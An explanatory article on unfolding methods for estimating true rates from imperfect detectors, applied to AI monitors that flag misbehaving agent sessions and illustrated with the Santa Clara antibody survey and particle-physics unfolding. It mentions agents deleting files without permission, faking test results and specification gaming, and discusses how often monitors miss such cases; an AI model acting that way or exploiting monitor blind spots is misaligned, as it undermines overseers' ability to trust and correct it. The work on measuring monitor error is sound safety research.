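# Estimating true rates of AI misbehaviour from imperfect detectors through unfolding

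## How a detector's count differs from the true rate

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies that run them often use a second program, called a monitor, to read the record of each session and flag the ones that look like misbehaviour, such as deleting files without permission or faking a test result. The number of flagged sessions can be far from the number in which an agent actually misbehaved. Particle physicists use statistical methods called unfolding to estimate true numbers from a detector's counts. CERN Courier's *How to unfold with AI* (2025) describes similar methods that astronomers use to remove a telescope's blur from images of the sky and that medical physicists use to correct CT and MRI scans.

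Suppose that agents misbehave in 100 of 100,000 sessions. The monitor has a sensitivity of 80%, which is the probability that it flags a real case, and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is the probability that it flags a harmless session. It then flags 80 of the 100 bad sessions and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 1,079 in all. The apparent rate of misbehaviour (the share of sessions flagged) is about 1.08%, roughly eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

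The flag count is also a poor measure of change in the true rate. If misbehaviour doubled to 200 sessions, flags would rise only from 1,079 to 1,158, or 7%. If misbehaviour stayed the same but the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, the monitor would raise about 100 extra flags, more than the doubling would produce.

### Rare cases

Only 80 of the 1,079 flags, about 7%, come from sessions in which an agent misbehaved, even though the monitor wrongly flags just one harmless session in a hundred. This is the base-rate effect. When real cases are rare, a small error rate across the many harmless ones can produce far more false flags than true ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives a medical example. If a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone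 who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson was mainly interested in software that detects computer break-ins. He assumed a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught all twenty of those records could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two thirds of its alarms were to be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and he thought nobody would bother to respond to them. He said his inputs were guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they change quite a lot.

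The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 97 to 99% of the agent runs that a detector flagged as failures had failed, but so had 87% of all runs in the test, far more than in any real deployment. The researchers had set the detector's threshold to give false alarms on 10% of trusted runs. At that false-alarm rate, if 1% of runs failed, about one flag in eleven would be correct even if the detector caught every failure.

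Existing monitors vary widely on both kinds of error. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples, half misbehaviour and half benign. Miss rates (one minus sensitivity) ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.7, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. Most of the models were fairly cheap, so the best available monitors may do better. Because half the samples are misbehaviour by design, the share of flags that are correct on this benchmark is a poor guide to that share in a deployment. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate can carry over if the deployed agents' sessions resemble the test samples.

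None of this identifies which 80 of the 1,079 flags are correct. A monitor can be good at estimating how many sessions were bad but mediocre at deciding whether a particular session was bad. For example, a monitor that misses 20 of 100 bad sessions and raises 20 false alarms flags 100 sessions, which matches the true number, but 40 of its verdicts are wrong. With only 5 false alarms, it would have 25 wrong verdicts, but its count would fall to 85.

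Machine-learning researchers call the population task quantification. Bunse (2022), in *Unification of Algorithms for Quantification and Unfolding*, pointed out that it is the same task as physicists' unfolding, and that researchers in the two fields have largely ignored each other's work. The individual and population tasks depend on the same error probabilities, as *Inequalities for Optimization of Classification Algorithms* (2025) shows for diagnostic tests. An investigator also needs an estimate of the base rate to work out how likely a single flag is to be correct.

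### The forward model

A yes-or-no monitor can err only by missing a case or raising a false alarm. Many monitors also grade severity, so they can put a session in the wrong category, calling a serious breach minor or the reverse. Some cases leave no record at all, because the agent worked on a machine without logging or, where the data are public reports, because nobody has reported the case yet. A team that rereads a sample of unflagged sessions will find ordinary misses but not these unrecorded cases, so the two are best kept separate. The detection efficiency for a category is the probability that a case in that category leaves any record.

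Particle physicists face nearly the same list. Schmitt (2016), in *Data Unfolding Methods in High Energy Physics*, describes events that a detector loses or records in the wrong bin (a bin is one range of a measured quantity, such as energy), together with look-alike events from other processes. One equation covers all of it:

d = R t + b

Here t is the true distribution, which lists how many cases fall in each category, detected or not, and d lists the counts the detector reports. R is the response matrix, a table that gives the probability of each detector output for each true category. The background, b, is the part of the counts that comes from outside all the categories. The equation holds on average, and actual counts vary around it by chance.

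For the monitor of the opening example, now with two grades of severity, an invented response matrix might look like this:

| Monitor's output | Truly harmless | Truly minor | Truly serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag: serious | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Flag: minor | 0.009 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| No flag | 0.990 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Column total (detection efficiency) | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Each column shows what happens to one kind of session. Of the serious sessions, 60% are flagged as serious, 20% are flagged as minor and 10% get no flag. The other 10% leave no record, so the column adds up to 0.90. Sensitivity is still 80% for both grades, and the false-alarm rate is still 1%.

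Suppose 80 of the 100 bad sessions are minor and 20 are serious. The expected number of "serious" flags is 0.001 × 99,900 + 0.10 × 80 + 0.60 × 20, or about 120. The same sum along the next row gives about 959 "minor" flags, and the total is 1,079 as before. Suppose also that staff plant 40 staged attacks in the logs to test the monitor, which flags 30 as serious and 10 as minor. These flags are the background, and they raise the monitor's counts to about 150 serious cases and 969 minor ones. Only 12 of the 150 are sessions in which an agent did something serious.

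Folding applies the response matrix to a supposed true distribution to predict what the detector would report. Unfolding does the reverse and estimates t from d and R. An analyst with a definite hypothesis about t can often fold that hypothesis and compare the prediction with the data instead of unfolding. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a doctoral thesis on data from the ATLAS detector at CERN, argues that folding is almost always at least as accurate as unfolding. By the thesis's rough count, about a third of published measurements from ATLAS and its sister experiment CMS still use unfolding. An unfolded result is useful because other people can work with it without a simulation of the detector and can combine it with results from a different detector. Similarly, unfolding could let two companies with different monitors compare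 their estimates of t, even though their flag counts are not comparable.

### Where the response matrix comes from

Physicists mostly get R from simulation. One program generates events whose true properties are known, and a second simulates how the detector would record them. The entry for true category j and output i is the number of events generated in j and recorded as i, divided by the total number generated in j, including those the detector missed.

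Outside physics, analysts rarely have a simulator they trust that much, so they instead compare the detector's output with the right answers on a calibration set, a group of cases with trusted labels. For AI monitors, people read and judge sessions to label them, or researchers build test cases with known answers.

Estimating a true rate requires a definition of misbehaviour and a unit of counting. Axelsson's installation has two intrusions or twenty suspicious log records a day, depending on what one counts. Similarly, an agent session with one bad command among three hundred can be counted as one bad session or as one bad command in three hundred. Yang and colleagues labelled a response as specification gaming (satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose) only if two experts agreed that the model had done so, because gaming is often hard to tell from incompetence. This rule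 gives clean labels, but real traffic also contains doubtful cases, and a monitor probably does worse on those.

People do not agree very well on such judgements. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), raters read the opening steps of an agent's plan, each of which looked harmless, and judged whether the plan was heading for an unethical act. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they averaged 0.464 overall and 0.359 in cybersecurity. They disagreed partly because it is hard to forecast from an incomplete record. But where raters differ about what counts, the "true" number of cases depends on the rater, and statistical correction cannot fix that.

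A response matrix can also be wrong for the deployment even when it is right for the calibration set. Kuusela (2025), in *Introduction to Unfolding Methods in High Energy Physics*, warns that its entries depend on how cases are spread within each category, as well as on how many cases the analyst had to count. For example, Yang and colleagues trained a small model to spot insecure code. In testing, it missed practically none of the insecure code but missed 86% of the specification gaming in coding tasks. If an analyst groups both as "misbehaviour in code", the monitor's sensitivity is 57% on an even mix, but about 23% in a deployment where nine cases in ten are gaming.

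The agents change as well. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* describes a test in which researchers made an agent's choices more random. The detector became worse at separating failures from successes when it used the old reference runs, but new reference runs restored its performance.

### Why running the model backwards can fail

Once R is known, the obvious way to estimate t is to subtract the background and invert the matrix, which means solving the equations for the true counts. This is usually possible when there are as many outputs as true categories. Schmitt notes that the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions. A single estimate, however, can be far from that average.

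In another invented case, a monitor sorts 1,000 misbehaving sessions into minor and serious, and its label is right 55% of the time. If 600 are truly minor and 400 serious, the monitor should report 510 minor and 490 serious. If 400 are truly minor and 600 serious, it should report 490 minor and 510 serious. Each reported count differs by only 20 between these two very different cases, and chance alone typically moves it by about 16. Inversion multiplies these chance errors by ten. If the monitor reports 530 minor cases instead of the expected 510, the estimate rises from 600 to 800. A report of 560, which is unlikely but possible, gives an estimate of 1,100 minor cases and minus 100 serious ones.

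With labels that are right 95% of the time, the multiplier would be only 1.1. The multiplier depends on how strongly the matrix mixes the categories. *An Unfolding Method for High Energy Physics Experiments* measures this mixing by the condition number, the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, which is 10 for the 55% monitor. Plain inversion gives satisfactory results only when most cases stay in their own category.

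With many bins, the inverted result becomes absurd. In a demonstration by Kuusela, no bin of the true histogram holds more than 500 events, but the inverted result swings between positive and negative values of around 10^13. Checking the inverted result against the data does not help. In a milder example, Schmitt folded his inverted result back through the matrix and it reproduced the data perfectly, even though neighbouring bins jumped up and down by large amounts. The data do not contain enough information to rule such solutions out.

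The usual remedy is regularisation, which is any restriction that stops the inversion from magnifying noise, though it adds some bias. Iterative Bayesian unfolding starts from an assumed distribution, revises it step by step, and regularises by stopping early. Because the analyst chooses the restriction, it is always somewhat arbitrary, and *Reporting Results in High Energy Physics Publications* (2019) argues that physicists should sometimes leave the inverse problem unsolved for that reason.

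Inverting the matrix magnifies noise less for the yes-or-no monitor of the opening example. The inversion reduces to a one-line formula, also used in disease surveys, that divides by sensitivity minus false-alarm rate. That difference is 0.79, so the division magnifies noise by only about a quarter. Still, the 1,079 flags would vary by about 32 from one batch of sessions to the next, so the estimate of 100 bad sessions would vary by about 40, even if both error rates were known exactly.

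## The Santa Clara antibody survey

In April 2020, researchers based at Stanford University set out to estimate how many people in Santa Clara County, California, had already caught COVID-19. They tested 3,330 residents for antibodies, which the body makes in response to an infection. Fifty tested positive, an apparent rate of 1.5% (Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues, 2020, *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*). This is about the simplest unfolding problem there is, with two true states (antibodies or none), two test results and a condition that few people have.

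The researchers concluded that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had antibodies. That implied 48,000 to 81,000 infections, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, and a death rate of 0.12% to 0.2% among infected people. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, put earlier estimates of this death rate from areas with outbreaks at 0.5% to 1%. Bendavid and colleagues posted their paper online on 17 April, before peer review, and 451 news outlets reported on it.

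The researchers' estimate is higher than the apparent rate because they first reweighted the sample to match the county by zip code, sex and ethnicity. Hispanic residents, for example, were 8% of the sample but 26% of the county, and they tested positive more often than white participants. Reweighting raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.8%. The researchers then corrected for the test's errors.

For that they needed a calibration set. The manufacturer had tested 371 blood samples taken before the pandemic, of which 369 came out negative, and all 30 of the samples tested at Stanford did too. With 399 of 401 known negatives testing negative, the false-alarm rate was about 0.5%. The test also caught 103 of 122 known positives, a sensitivity of 84%. (The paper gives 80.3%, but its own estimate from the pooled data matches 84%.)

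### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

The one-line correction for a yes-or-no detector comes from Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. Let r be the share of the people tested who have antibodies, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. The apparent rate p includes both true and false positives:

p = s r + f (1 − r)

Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = r (s − f), so

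r = (p − f) / (s − f)

Before any reweighting, the formula gives (1.50 − 0.50) / (84.4 − 0.5), or about 1.2%, for Santa Clara. On these figures, about 16 of the 50 positives were false. If s equals f, the test flags people at the same rate whether or not they have antibodies, and the formula divides by zero.

All three inputs are estimates, so r inherits an error from each. A small error in p changes r by 1/(s − f) times as much. An error in f changes it by (1 − r)/(s − f) times as much, in the opposite direction, and an error in s by r/(s − f) times as much. Squaring these factors and multiplying each by the chance variance of its input gives the approximate variance of r:

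[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + r² s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of people surveyed, n₀ the number of known negatives and n₁ the number of known positives. When r is small, the factor r² brings the sensitivity term close to 0, while (1 − r)² stays close to 1. The apparent rate also gets close to f, so the false-alarm term is about n/n₀ times as large as the survey term. The false-alarm term is therefore much the larger of the two when there are far fewer known negatives than people surveyed.

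Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate accounts for 72% of the variance in the Santa Clara estimate, survey sampling for 27% and uncertainty about sensitivity for about 1%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 2.1%. Testing another 401 known negatives would have cut the standard error by about 20%, compared with about 7% for testing another 3,330 residents. The researchers later learned that the manufacturer's test had correctly cleared 368 of 371 known negatives, one fewer than they had assumed. Correcting for that one blood sample lowers the estimate from 1.2% to 0.9%, a difference of about 5,700 people in a county of 1.94 million.

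Smaller calibration sets make the corrected estimate even less certain. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give the example of an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The calibration set had only 32 known negatives, one of which had tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

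### Negative estimates

The AI monitor of the opening example flagged 1,079 of 100,000 sessions and had a sensitivity of 80%. The estimate of the true rate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated true rate | Estimated bad sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.23% | 226 |
| 1.0% | 0.10% | 100 |
| 1.1% | −0.03% | −27 |

Telling these rows apart takes a lot of labelling. If an investigator checks 10,000 harmless sessions and the monitor has flagged 100 of them, the standard error on the false-alarm rate is 0.1 percentage points, which is the full difference between one row and the next. The investigator would need about 100,000 harmless sessions to reduce the resulting error in the estimated number of bad sessions to 40, the same as the error from chance variation in the flags.

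A negative rate is impossible, but the formula gives a negative estimate whenever the apparent rate is below the assumed false-alarm rate. Edwards and colleagues explain that no true rate could have produced such an apparent rate, given those error rates. Sometimes the cause is chance. Even if agents never misbehaved and the investigator knew f exactly, about half of all batches would give a negative estimate. A clearly negative estimate suggests that the calibration set doesn't resemble the cases the detector is now used on. An analyst who replaces negative estimates with zero and then averages many batches will get too high a rate, because the estimates that are too high remain uncorrected.

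### Could all the positives be false?

Critics of the survey argued that all 50 positives might be false. With only 401 known negatives, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate extended to 1.7%. At that rate, 3,330 people with no antibodies would produce about 57 positives. A rate of 1.5% would explain all 50. With that rate, a calibration set of 401 would contain two or fewer false alarms about 6% of the time, which is unlikely but hard to dismiss.

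Bendavid and colleagues had themselves warned that a false-alarm rate above 2.1% would bring their estimate below 1%. But they calculated that threshold from the reweighted rate of 2.8%. A much lower false-alarm rate would have the same effect on an estimate based on the 1.5% they observed.

The researchers' uncertainty intervals were also too narrow. With an allowance for participants from the same household, their interval was 1.5% to 4.2% before they corrected for test errors. After the correction, using the pooled calibration data, it was 2.0% to 3.5%. Correcting for an uncertain error rate should have made it wider. Gelman and Carpenter say the researchers misapplied the delta method, the straight-line approximation that also gives the variance formula above. Even when applied correctly, the method can understate the uncertainty here. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using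 an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that the probability distribution for the infection rate has a second peak at zero, which an approximation around the main estimate can miss. The Stanford Daily reported that Gelman had written on his blog that the researchers should apologise.

On 27 April, Bendavid and colleagues issued a revision with far more calibration data. They pooled 13 sets of known negatives, in which 3,308 of 3,324 samples tested negative, so the estimated false-alarm rate was still about 0.5%. They also replaced the delta method with a bootstrap, redrawing each dataset at random many times and recalculating the result. The prevalence estimate was now 1.2% without reweighting (interval 0.7% to 1.8%) and 2.8% with it (interval 1.3% to 4.7%).

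The extra samples help only if the test's false-alarm rate was the same everywhere. Seven of the 13 sets had no false alarms in 2,412 samples, while the other six had 16 in 912, or 1.75%. Grouping the sets by their results exaggerates the difference, but one set alone had no false alarms in 1,102 samples, when about five would be expected at the pooled rate. Gelman and Carpenter cite an analysis by the statistician Will Fithian, who found that a single rate doesn't fit the 13 sets. Once he let the rate vary between sets, he could no longer reject an infection rate of zero. If the survey's false-alarm rate matched that of the seven sets with none, about 1.8% of participants had antibodies, but if it matched that of the other six, the estimate is negative.

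The researchers replied that the true rate couldn't be zero, because the county already had about 1,000 confirmed cases. This is right, but it only shows that the rate was at least about 0.05%. They also argued that zero true positives would require a test with perfect sensitivity. This is a mistake, because if nobody is infected, the test has no infections to miss.

The survey's data on symptoms are better evidence. Of the 188 participants who said they had lost their sense of smell in the past two months, 21 tested positive, or 11%, compared with about 0.9% of everyone else. A false-alarm rate of 1.5% would produce only about three positives among the 188. Other respiratory infections can also affect smell, and the test raised two false alarms in a set of 52 samples that included some of those infections. Even that higher rate would produce only about seven false alarms among the 188, so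 probably at least a dozen of the positives were real.

### Priors on the error rates

Gelman and Carpenter used Bayesian inference to account for uncertainty about the test when estimating the infection rate. They gave the infection rate, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate each a prior, a distribution assumed before seeing the data. They weighted every combination of the three by how well it predicted the survey and calibration counts. Since each rate must lie between 0 and 1, the estimated infection rate can't be negative. One apparent rate can't determine three unknowns, so the estimate depends heavily on what the analyst assumes or knows about the test.

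They got a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% using flat priors and the calibration data from the first version of the survey. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) reran this model in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* and got an interval of 0.09% to 1.84%.

For the revised data, Gelman and Carpenter used a hierarchical model. It treats the error rates in each calibration study as draws from a common distribution, and the rates in the survey itself as one more draw. The model requires a prior for how much the error rates vary between studies. With a weak prior, the interval for the infection rate was 0 to 16%. Since 1.5% of people tested positive, an infection rate of 16% would mean that the test had caught only about one infection in ten. The researchers had just three sets of known positives, too few for the model to rule out a detection rate that low.

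Gelman and Carpenter thought such a low sensitivity was unrealistic, so they chose a stronger prior, under which a new study's sensitivity would usually fall between 78% and 87%. This gave an interval of 0.1% to 2.1%.

| Analysis, without reweighting | Assumption about error rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bendavid and colleagues, revised | Same in every study | 0.7% to 1.8% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, first-version data | Same in every study | 0 to 1.8% |
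| Gelman and Carpenter, revised data | Vary, weak prior | 0 to 16% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, revised data | Vary, stronger prior | 0.1% to 2.1% |

This answer depends so much on the prior that one could object it isn't worth much. They respond that pooling the studies is also a strong assumption, since it amounts to a prior that the error rates don't vary at all between studies. I think that is right, and the Bayesian version at least makes the assumption easy to see and change.

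By that account, the survey is compatible with anything from about 2 to 43 times as many infections as confirmed cases. Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data didn't support the original claim of 50 to 85 times, which rests on the reweighted rate, because the data were consistent with both that range and an infection rate near zero. Johns Hopkins' review of the first version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, also found the claim unsupported. Neither side disputed that confirmed cases undercounted infections.

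Outside evidence from the same weeks is mixed. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reports antibodies in one of 1,000 blood donors (0.1%) and one of 387 hospital patients (0.26%) in the San Francisco Bay Area. At a true rate of 1.2%, about 12 donors and five patients would be expected to have antibodies, although blood donors are probably healthier than average. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* cites a higher estimate of 0.9% for California as a whole.

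### Who took part

A separate dispute concerned the researchers' use of Facebook advertisements to recruit participants. The Petrie-Flom Center (2020), a health-law centre at Harvard, published the objection that people who suspected they had had COVID-19 were more likely to volunteer, because tests were hard to get. If infected people were twice as likely to take part, the county's true rate would be about half the sample's. Calibrating the test better wouldn't reveal this bias, because the error rates only describe results for people who take the test.

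Bendavid and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their revision but thought it was small. Registration filled within about a day, which they believed favoured quick responders over people who had been ill, and many participants seemed wealthy and healthy. They also estimated that if people with a cough and fever had been three times too common in the sample, correcting for this would remove only two to four positives and lower the reweighted estimate from 2.8% to 2.7% or 2.6%.

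However, cough and fever were only weakly related to testing positive. Loss of smell was a much stronger sign, and the same calculation with that symptom removes about 13 of the 50 positives. The estimate without reweighting then falls from 1.2% to about 0.8%. The factor of three is a guess in both cases, and the survey has no data to replace it. Reweighting by zip code, sex and ethnicity doesn't help, because within each of those groups people who had been ill may still have been more likely to sign up.

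## Iterative Bayesian unfolding at particle colliders

The Santa Clara researchers wanted a single number, the share of people with antibodies. Physicists at a particle collider usually want a whole histogram, such as the number of collisions that produced a jet (a narrow spray of particles) in each of several dozen energy ranges, or bins. Some collisions end up in the wrong bin because the detector measures every energy with some error. Others are missing from the histogram because particles escape through gaps in the detector's coverage or because the collision fails the physicists' selection rules.

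Modest measurement errors can greatly distort event counts, because the number of events usually falls steeply as energy rises. Suppose one energy bin contains 10,000 events and the next higher bin contains 1,000, and the detector puts 10% of each bin's events in the other. The higher bin loses 100 events and gains 1,000, so its measured count is 1,900, nearly double the true number. The same base-rate effect occurs when detecting rare misbehaviour.

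Inverting the response matrix would correct for the detector's distortions on average, but it magnifies noise. Iterative Bayesian unfolding (IBU) instead estimates the true histogram in small steps. *Improved iterative Bayesian unfolding* (D'Agostini, 2010) explains the method and revises the version D'Agostini introduced to particle physics in 1995.

### The algorithm

The method rests on one calculation. If the detector records an event in output i, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it came from true bin j:

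P(j | i) = R_ij p_j / Σ_k R_ik p_k

Here R_ij is the entry in the response matrix for output i and true bin j, and p_j is the share of events that the analyst currently believes fall in bin j. The sum in the denominator runs over all the true bins. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a prior for the share of events in each true bin. A flat prior gives every bin the same share.
2. Use Bayes' theorem to find which true bins the events in each output probably came from.
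3. Split each observed count among the true bins in those proportions.
4. Add up the events assigned to each true bin and divide by that bin's detection efficiency, to allow for events that left no record.
5. Use the result as the prior for another pass.

One formula covers a full pass:

t_j(new) = (1 / ε_j) Σ_i [ d_i R_ij t_j / Σ_k R_ik t_k ]

In this formula, t_j is the current estimate of the number of events in true bin j, t_j(new) is the estimate after the pass, and d_i is the number of events the detector reported in output i. The detection efficiency ε_j is the sum of column j of the response matrix. The outer sum runs over the outputs and the inner one over the true bins. The formula uses numbers of events where Bayes' theorem used shares, but the result is the same because the total cancels.

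The formula assumes there is no background. *Tools for Unbinned Unfolding* (Milton, Mikuni and colleagues, 2025) says that physicists usually subtract the background from the observed counts before the first pass. D'Agostini prefers to treat each source of background as an extra true bin, so that the algorithm also estimates how many events each source contributed. An analyst who already knows the background can instead add it to the denominator, which assigns the right share of each count to background.

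The formula can be applied to quantities other than energy, and the bins don't need to have an order. One of D'Agostini's test matrices sends most events from the lowest true bin to the highest outputs, and most from the highest true bin to the lowest outputs. Bourbeau and Hampel-Arias (2018) give the example of diseases as the true categories and symptoms as the outputs in their paper on *PyUnfold*, a software package for scientists outside particle physics. The formula would work just as well for the severity grades of an AI monitor, with "flag: serious", "flag: minor" and "no flag" as the outputs.

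### A worked example

Consider an invented detector with two true bins, A and B, and two outputs, 1 and 2. Its response matrix is:

| | Truly A | Truly B |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Output 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Column total (detection efficiency) | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The detector loses 10% of the events in A and 20% of those in B. It reports 500 events in output 1 and 360 in output 2.

With a flat prior, an event in output 1 came from A with probability 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or 0.778, and from B with probability 0.222. An event in output 2 came from A with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25, and from B with probability 0.75. Bin A therefore gets 389 of the 500 events in output 1 and 90 of the 360 in output 2, or 479 in all. Bin B gets the other 111 and 270, or 381. Dividing by the efficiencies gives 479 / 0.9 = 532 events in A and 381 / 0.8 = 476 in B.

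The second pass starts from 532 and 476 instead of equal numbers. The probability that an event in output 1 came from A is now (0.7 × 532) / (0.7 × 532 + 0.2 × 476) = 0.796, and the probability for an event in output 2 is 0.271. Bin A gets 398 + 98 = 496 of the recorded events and bin B gets the other 364. Dividing by the efficiencies again gives 551 and 455.

The last two columns of this table show what the detector should report if each estimate were true:

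| Passes | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Predicted output 1 | Predicted output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat start) | 500 | 500 | 450 | 400 |
| 1 | 532 | 476 | 468 | 392 |
| 2 | 551 | 455 | 477 | 383 |
| 3 | 564 | 440 | 483 | 377 |
| 5 | 581 | 421 | 491 | 369 |
| 10 | 596 | 404 | 498 | 362 |
| Limit | 600 | 400 | 500 | 360 |

The estimates approach 600 and 400, which reproduce the observed counts exactly. Each pass closes a little over a quarter of the remaining gap. The method would converge faster if the detector mixed the bins less, and a single pass would be enough if it never put an event in the wrong bin.

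### Why the estimates converge

The update is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for finding the most likely explanation of incomplete data. Here, the missing data are each event's true bin. Let n_ij be the number of events from true bin j that the detector recorded in output i. Physicists see only d_i, the sum of n_ij over all true bins j.

Suppose for a moment that they could see every n_ij. Collider counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for the number of independent events in a fixed period, and n_ij has an average of R_ij t_j. *Analysis of distorted measurements* (2016) gives the logarithm of the probability of these counts. Summed over the outputs for one true bin, and leaving out a constant, it is:

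Σ_i [ n_ij ln(R_ij t_j) − R_ij t_j ]

The best estimate of t_j makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives (Σ_i n_ij) / t_j = ε_j, so t_j is the number of recorded events from bin j divided by the efficiency ε_j. This is the maximisation step, and it matches step 4 of the algorithm.

Since the n_ij are hidden, EM replaces them with their expected values, given the observed counts and the current estimate. Each of the d_i events in output i came from bin j with probability R_ij t_j / Σ_k R_ik t_k, so the expected value of n_ij is d_i times that probability. This expectation step matches steps 2 and 3, and combining it with the maximisation step gives exactly the update formula.

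The link to EM brings two guarantees, which Kuusela sets out in his lectures. Dempster and colleagues proved in 1977 that a pass of EM never lowers the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the estimate were true. Vardi and colleagues proved in 1985 that for this problem the estimates converge to a maximum of the likelihood. In the worked example, the observed counts are more than 100 times less probable under the flat start of 500 and 500 than under the final answer of 600 and 400. After one pass they are about 12 times less probable, and after two passes 3.6 times.

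Plain inversion also gives 600 and 400 here, because when it produces no negative numbers, its answer is also the maximum-likelihood one. D'Agostini objects to inversion in principle, because the response matrix relates true numbers to expected counts, and chance has already altered the counts an analyst has. But if D'Agostini's algorithm runs for long enough, it usually arrives at the same answer, with the same magnified noise. When inversion gives no negative numbers, any advantage of IBU over it has to come from stopping early, which the next section covers.

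### Richardson and Lucy

Two researchers had independently found the same algorithm about twenty years before D'Agostini. To sharpen blurred pictures, Richardson (1972), in *Bayesian-Based Iterative Method of Image Restoration*, treated the sharp image, the blurred image and the blur as probability distributions and applied Bayes' theorem. Light from one point in a scene spreads over several pixels in a blurred photograph, just as events from one true bin of a collider histogram spread over several outputs.

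*An iterative technique for the rectification of observed distributions* (Lucy, 1974) addresses problems in astronomy, including how fast stars spin. Astronomers can only measure the part of a star's rotation that moves its surface towards or away from Earth, so a fast-spinning star looks slow if one of its poles points at us. If the stars' axes point in random directions, the response is known exactly, and Lucy's method recovers the distribution of true speeds from the measured ones.

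Lucy also proved that the likelihood rises if each pass applies only a small enough fraction of the correction. In his numerical trials it also rose with the full correction, and he guessed that it always would. The 1977 theorem on EM showed that the likelihood at least never falls.

His paper also explains why the early passes correct broad errors faster than narrow ones. If the predicted counts are wrong over a range of values wider than the detector's blur, roughly one pass will fix the error. Narrow bumps and dips mostly average out when the analyst folds the estimate, so each pass changes them only slightly. *Iterative unfolding with the Richardson-Lucy algorithm* (2012) found the same pattern in tests on distributions with one to six oscillations, where the method converged more slowly on those with more oscillations. Since noise tends to produce narrow features, the first few passes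 pick up most of the real structure and relatively little of the noise, but a genuine narrow peak also takes many passes to appear.

Astronomers call the method the Richardson-Lucy algorithm, and it became standard in their field. STScI, which runs the Hubble Space Telescope's science operations, described it as the most widely used technique for restoring Hubble's images. Kuusela lists further rediscoveries in medical tomography in 1982 and in particle physics in 1983 and 1987. *Analysis of distorted measurements* proposes that everyone call it "EM unfolding", but particle physicists still mostly name it after D'Agostini or call it Bayesian.

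### Negative counts and totals

IBU can't produce negative counts, because it only multiplies, adds and divides non-negative numbers. If the detector in the worked example had reported 500 events in output 1 and 100 in output 2, inversion would give about 737 events in A and -79 in B. IBU would instead approach 667 in A and zero in B. This answer predicts outputs of 467 and 133 rather than the observed 500 and 100, but no possible true distribution has a higher likelihood.

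This guarantee can fail if the analyst subtracts the background first, because chance can leave a negative count in some output and make the result negative. The method can also overestimate rare categories on average, as replacing negative prevalence estimates with zero does. A bin that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the data, because each pass multiplies the previous estimate.

With no background, the events assigned to the bins also add up to the total number of recorded events after every pass. In the worked example, the first pass assigned 479 recorded events to A and 381 to B, and the second assigned 496 and 364. Both pairs add up to the 860 recorded events. The estimated number of true events can still change because the bins have different efficiencies. In the example, it is 1,008 after the first pass and 1,000 in the limit.

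### Uncertainty

D'Agostini's 1995 version calculated uncertainties with standard error-propagation formulas, which work well only when the counts are large and the relative errors small. His 2010 version estimates them by random sampling. Each trial draws a plausible response matrix, given the limited number of simulated events used to estimate it, and a plausible expected count for each output, given the observed count. It then splits these counts randomly among the true bins, using probabilities from Bayes' theorem, and corrects for efficiency. The spread of the results over many trials shows how uncertain the estimate is.

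Sampling the response matrix would matter more for an AI monitor than for most collider measurements, because physicists can often simulate millions of events, while human reviewers may label only a few hundred sessions for calibration.

Bourbeau and Hampel-Arias, citing the physicist Tim Adye, explain another flaw in the 1995 formulas. The formulas assume that the proportions the analyst uses to split the counts do not depend on those counts. This is true in the first pass, but from the second pass on, the prior comes from the same data. If output 1 happens to get too many events, the first pass overestimates A, and the second pass then assigns even more events to A.

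In the worked example, if the observed counts are Poisson distributed and the analyst runs the method until it converges, treating the proportions as fixed gives a standard error of about 22 on the 600 events in A. Following the effect of each count through every pass gives about 37.

### ATLAS measurements

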